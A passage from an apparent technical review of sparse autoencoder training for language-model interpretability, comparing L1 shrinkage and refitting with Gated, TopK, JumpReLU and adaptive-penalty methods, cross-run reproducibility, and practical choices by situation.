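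The refitted and original autoencoders share every encoder row and decoder direction, so any improvement from refitting must come from better magnitudes. The refitted and Gated autoencoders have equivalent architectures and neither has shrinkage, so the remaining gap between them must come from what they learned in training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues attribute it to the Gated autoencoder's better encoder and decoder directions.

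The control also froze the encoder biases, so some of the gap could come from the thresholds at which latents activate. L1 autoencoders tend to have many weakly active latents, which raise L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that pruning these latents might close part of the gap with little compute.

GELU-1L has only one layer, but Gao and colleagues' refinement test gave a similar result on larger models. Even the best magnitudes for each input closed only part of the gap to TopK.

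### Comparing decoders without their encoders

To find out whether the remaining gap comes from the decoder, Rajamanoharan and colleagues discarded the encoders and used gradient pursuit to choose latents and activations for each input. This let them compare the decoders independently of the encoders they were trained with. They treated the result as a practical upper limit on what an encoder could achieve, although gradient pursuit doesn't guarantee the best choice of latents.

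Gated decoders had a small advantage at most target sparsities, but the best L1 decoder came close to the best Gated decoder. The L1 decoder came from an autoencoder with about 99 active latents per input, compared with about 20 to 30 for the Gated one, so L1 training can learn a good set of directions if the penalty is weak. Decoders from more heavily penalised L1 autoencoders often did worse, even when gradient pursuit used as few latents per input as those autoencoders did.

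Replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit helped the L1 autoencoders more than the Gated ones. A learned rescaling and shift didn't account for this difference, so the L1 encoders must also have been choosing latents less well. Together, the two experiments suggest that a strong penalty damages both the decoder and the choice of latents, and that a refit doesn't repair most of this damage.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that many of the 99 latents may be barely active, so the best L1 autoencoder may have been effectively sparser than its L0 implies.

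### Gated, TopK and JumpReLU training

A Gated encoder computes a gate score $\pi_i$ and a separate magnitude for each latent. The latent is active if its gate score is positive, and the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ uses only the magnitude. The training loss is

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_i) + \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{gate}}\|_2^2 .$$

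The penalty lowers the gate scores without directly lowering the magnitudes. The last term trains the gates to detect useful latents by requiring a second reconstruction, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{gate}}$, built from the positive gate scores and a frozen copy of the decoder. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues let this term train the decoder as well, performance fell. The change exposed the decoder to penalised scores, so the result supports their explanation that the penalty harms the decoder's directions.

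A Gated autoencoder's second reconstruction increases the compute for each training step by 50%. Total training time usually rises by much less, because much of it is spent generating the language model's activations. The two encoder paths use the same weights up to a scale factor for each latent, so a Gated autoencoder has only two more parameters per latent than an ordinary one. At many sites in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, Gated autoencoders needed half as many active latents as L1 autoencoders for the same loss recovered, even though the L1 autoencoders had more latents in total to make up for the difference in compute.

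TopK needs no penalty because it keeps the $k$ largest scores and trains on squared error alone. Gao and colleagues found that it beat ReLU autoencoders by a margin that grew with size, and that it was comparable to Gated. Its costs are different:

- Every token gets exactly $k$ latents, however simple or complicated it is.
- Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in their tests. Initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and adding a loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error, cut this to 7% in an autoencoder with 16 million latents.
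- The autoencoder overfits to its $k$, so using many more latents after training makes reconstructions substantially worse. Training with two values of $k$ at once fixes this but slightly worsens results at the original $k$.

JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and leaves scores above it unchanged. Training can then penalise the number of active latents instead of the size of their activations. But small changes in a threshold usually have no effect on the output, so training needs an approximate gradient, and how to approximate it is another design choice. The jump in JumpReLU and Gated activations also causes problems for attribution methods that add up gradients along a path, such as integrated gradients.

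Better reconstruction doesn't establish that the latents are easier to interpret. In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' blinded study of 342 latents from Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, raters scored Gated latents 0.13 points higher on a scale from 0 to 2 (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26). Delisle and Tan cite a similar result from the 2025 SAEBench study, in which a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction didn't reliably improve concept detection, disentanglement or automated interpretability.

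### A weak penalty followed by a threshold

Since weakly penalised autoencoders can learn good decoders, another option is to train with a small L1 coefficient and remove the weakest activations afterwards. After training, Gao and colleagues replaced the ReLU with either a fixed threshold or TopK. They found that this sometimes gave better reconstructions than training with a stronger penalty at a similar L0. For autoencoders trained with a ReLU, the threshold and TopK versions performed almost identically.

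The one-latent formula helps explain the improvement. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty removes latents whose true strength is below 0.5 and subtracts 0.5 from the rest. With $\lambda = 0.2$, it subtracts only 0.1, and a threshold of 0.4 then removes the same latents:

| True strength | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.2$ | $\lambda = 0.2$, then a threshold of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
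| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The same latents are active in both cases, but the weak penalty causes one-fifth as much shrinkage. A refit can remove most of the remaining shrinkage. It should come after thresholding, because the best gains depend on which latents are still active.

Thresholding can also make reconstruction worse. An autoencoder trained with 100 active latents may spread a concept over several weak ones, and removing them loses that part of the reconstruction. This may be why the method helped only in some cases. Testing it takes little compute, though, since one trained autoencoder can be evaluated at many thresholds.

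### Changing the penalty for each latent

Chaudhry and colleagues propose keeping L1 but adjusting its strength for each latent. They argue that overlapping decoder directions cause both shrinkage and dead latents, which they call feature starvation. When directions overlap strongly, a small change in the input can cause a large change in the best sparse activations. An encoder with a single matrix and a ReLU can't reproduce such changes, so training pushes some latents' scores below zero, where they receive no gradient.

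The paper's adaptive elastic net combines the weighted L1 penalty described earlier with a small penalty on squared activations. The squared penalty limits how much the optimal activations can change when the input changes. By the paper's theorem, if the input changes by a distance $\delta$, the activations change by at most $\delta/(2\sqrt{2\lambda_2})$. At the paper's setting of $\lambda_2 = 10^{-4}$, this bound is about $35\delta$, so the guarantee is loose.

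Each latent's penalty weight is inversely proportional to the square root of its average activation. The weights are scaled so that a latent would have a weight of 1 if its average equalled the mean for the most active 5% of latents, and no weight can exceed 10. Training starts with a uniform penalty and gradually moves to these weights.

Chaudhry and colleagues prove that an idealised version removes L1 shrinkage, but the practical formula leaves some shrinkage. Every latent outside the most active 5% has an average below that group's mean, so its weight is above 1. With 4,096 latents, the most active 5% is a group of 205. No latent's average can be more than 205 times the group's mean, so no weight can fall below about 0.07.

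They measure shrinkage by dividing the average L1 norm of the reconstructions by that of the inputs. On Pythia-70M with about 128 active latents, this ratio was 0.876 for their adaptive method and 0.954 for TopK. Like the L2 ratio, it also falls when the reconstruction misses part of the input. A reconstruction with accurate activations that explains a fraction $E$ of the variance should have roughly $\sqrt{E}$ times the input's length. TopK explained 90.4% of the variance, which predicts a ratio of 0.951, so its measured ratio gives no sign of shrinkage. The adaptive method explained 85.4%, which predicts 0.924. Its measured ratio is about 5% lower, which suggests that some shrinkage remains. This estimate is rough because it treats L1 norms as L2 lengths and ignores the average input.

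The same correction probably applies to the loss of up to 25% that they report for plain L1 at an L0 of about 22. They don't give the variance explained for that autoencoder, but TopK at an L0 of 16 explained 68%. Explaining only that much would by itself lower the ratio to about 0.82, so parts of the input that the L1 autoencoder fails to reconstruct could account for much of the 25%.

The ratio can also be close to 1 when the reconstruction is poor. In a synthetic test with strongly overlapping directions, it was 0.996 for both methods at an L0 of about 16, though each explained only about half the variance. All the directions in that test shared a large common component, so the inputs had nearly the same length and direction. Reproducing that component was enough to bring the ratio close to 1.

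The adaptive method explained more of the variance than TopK in that synthetic test, but less on both language models, where it mostly had fewer dead latents:

| Model | Approximate L0 | Dead, TopK | Dead, adaptive | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Pythia-70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 76.0% | 71.9% |
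| Pythia-70M | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 90.4% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 50.5% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 58.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 65.6% | 46.9% |

Chaudhry and colleagues deliberately ran TopK without the extra loss that Gao and colleagues use to revive dead latents. The table therefore compares the two methods without such aids and understates how well TopK can perform in practice. These results give little reason to prefer the adaptive penalty if the main concern is accurate magnitudes.

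### Penalising magnitudes for reproducibility

Methods designed to avoid shrinkage can lose the reproducibility across training runs that L1 gives the most important latents. Delisle and Tan compared five training methods. The table gives the percentage of the 50 most important latents that had a close match in another run:

| Method | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
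| TopK | 5.5 | 10 | 56 | 90 |
| BatchTopK | 17.5 | 14 | 62 | 90 |
| JumpReLU | 11.5 | 12 | 61 | 75 |
| Gated | 11 | 86 | 99 | 63 |
| ReLU with L1 | 100 | 98.5 | 97 | 95 |

In the first three models, more than 96% of the variance lies along one direction. In Gemma 2 9B, the figure is 70%, and TopK does almost as well as L1.

A further experiment on GPT-2 showed that the benefit depends on penalising the magnitudes themselves. With only its usual L1 penalty on the gates, a Gated autoencoder had 11% of its top latents match. Adding a penalty on the magnitudes raised this to 98%. A weaker version of the added penalty gave 89% when its gradient was applied only to the parameters that set magnitudes, and 10% when it was applied only through the shared encoder rows.

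The improvement is concentrated among the most important latents. Across the whole GPT-2 dictionary, adding an L1 term to TopK raised the share of latents with a match from 46% to 57%. On Pythia-1.4B, an L1 coefficient of 0.1 raised the match rate for the top 50 latents from 10% to 94% with almost no change in L0 or error. But a coefficient of 10 reduced L0 from 64 to about 8 and more than doubled the error outside the dominant direction.

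Anyone who adds this term should test for shrinkage again, because TopK no longer guarantees its absence. Computing γ outside the dominant direction would give a clearer answer than checking the reconstruction error or the coefficient. The reconstruction error could stay stable despite shrinkage. On GPT-2, where the autoencoders explained about 86% of the variance outside the dominant direction, lowering every activation by 4% would raise the remaining error by only 1%, and a slight improvement in the directions could cancel that rise. The coefficient's effect depends on how the code computes the squared error. A value of 0.3 subtracts 0.15 from an isolated latent if the code sums the squared error over coordinates, but about 115 if it averages over GPT-2's 768 coordinates.

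Delisle and Tan used the L1 term to test their explanation. As a repair, they instead recommend removing the dominant direction from the inputs before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. With no magnitude penalty, this raised the match rate for the top 50 from 6% to 99.5% on Qwen-2.5-7B and from 5.5% to 73% on GPT-2. It also reduced the error outside the dominant direction by up to 34%.

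### Choosing by situation

Refitting is usually the better choice for a published autoencoder with labels, because retraining changes the latents that the labels describe. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 runs, 78% of the latents in one L1 autoencoder had a close match in another trained the same way, but only 47% did when both autoencoders used TopK. Retraining with the same method could therefore leave about a fifth to a half of the labels without a matching latent, and switching from L1 to TopK might leave more.

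If the analysis uses only the order of a latent's activations, it may not need a refit. If it uses their size, the next step is to fit gains with the encoder and decoder directions frozen. Shifts are also worth considering if the latents have few weak false activations. If the squared error is still too high for the planned analysis after refinement, better gains won't help, so there is no reason to keep refitting them.

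Some published autoencoders have many barely active latents. For these, raising the threshold before fitting the gains can reduce L0 without changing any latent's strongest examples, so labels based on those examples should still apply. If the analysis ranks latents by importance in a model with a dominant direction, Delisle and Tan suggest leaving out latents whose squared cosine with that direction is at least 0.01. This removed less than 4% of live latents and raised the match rate for the remaining top 50 to between 77.5% and 96% without retraining.

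For a new training run, there is little reason to use a strong L1 penalty and correct it later, because the correction does not fix the worse directions and choice of latents that the penalty produces. TopK is the simplest alternative if a fixed number of latents per token is acceptable and the training code includes measures against dead latents. Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders let that number vary. A project that has to keep a ReLU can train with a weak penalty, then apply a threshold, then refit. It also helps to measure how much of the variance lies along the first principal component before training. If it is above about 90%, it is better to remove that direction first and train with two seeds to check whether the important latents recur.

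A gain refit is unlikely to be enough when the reconstruction has to replace the model's own activations. In Wright and Sharkey's experiments, even training the decoder along with the gains closed only about a quarter of the perplexity gap. Retraining without a penalty on magnitudes is a better starting point, and Karvonen's fine-tuning on the model's predictions can reduce the remaining damage. Refitting first can still make sense when compute is limited. Wright and Sharkey's refits mostly converged within 30 million tokens, whereas Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained each GELU-1L autoencoder on about 1.2 billion activations.

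Even without shrinkage, a large autoencoder's reconstructions may be poor substitutes for the original activations. Gao and colleagues inserted the reconstructions of their 16-million-latent TopK autoencoder into GPT-4 and recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to an all-zero output, but the resulting predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. If an experiment needs the model's exact behaviour, the remaining option is to add the reconstruction error back as a separate term and report how much of the effect passes through that term.
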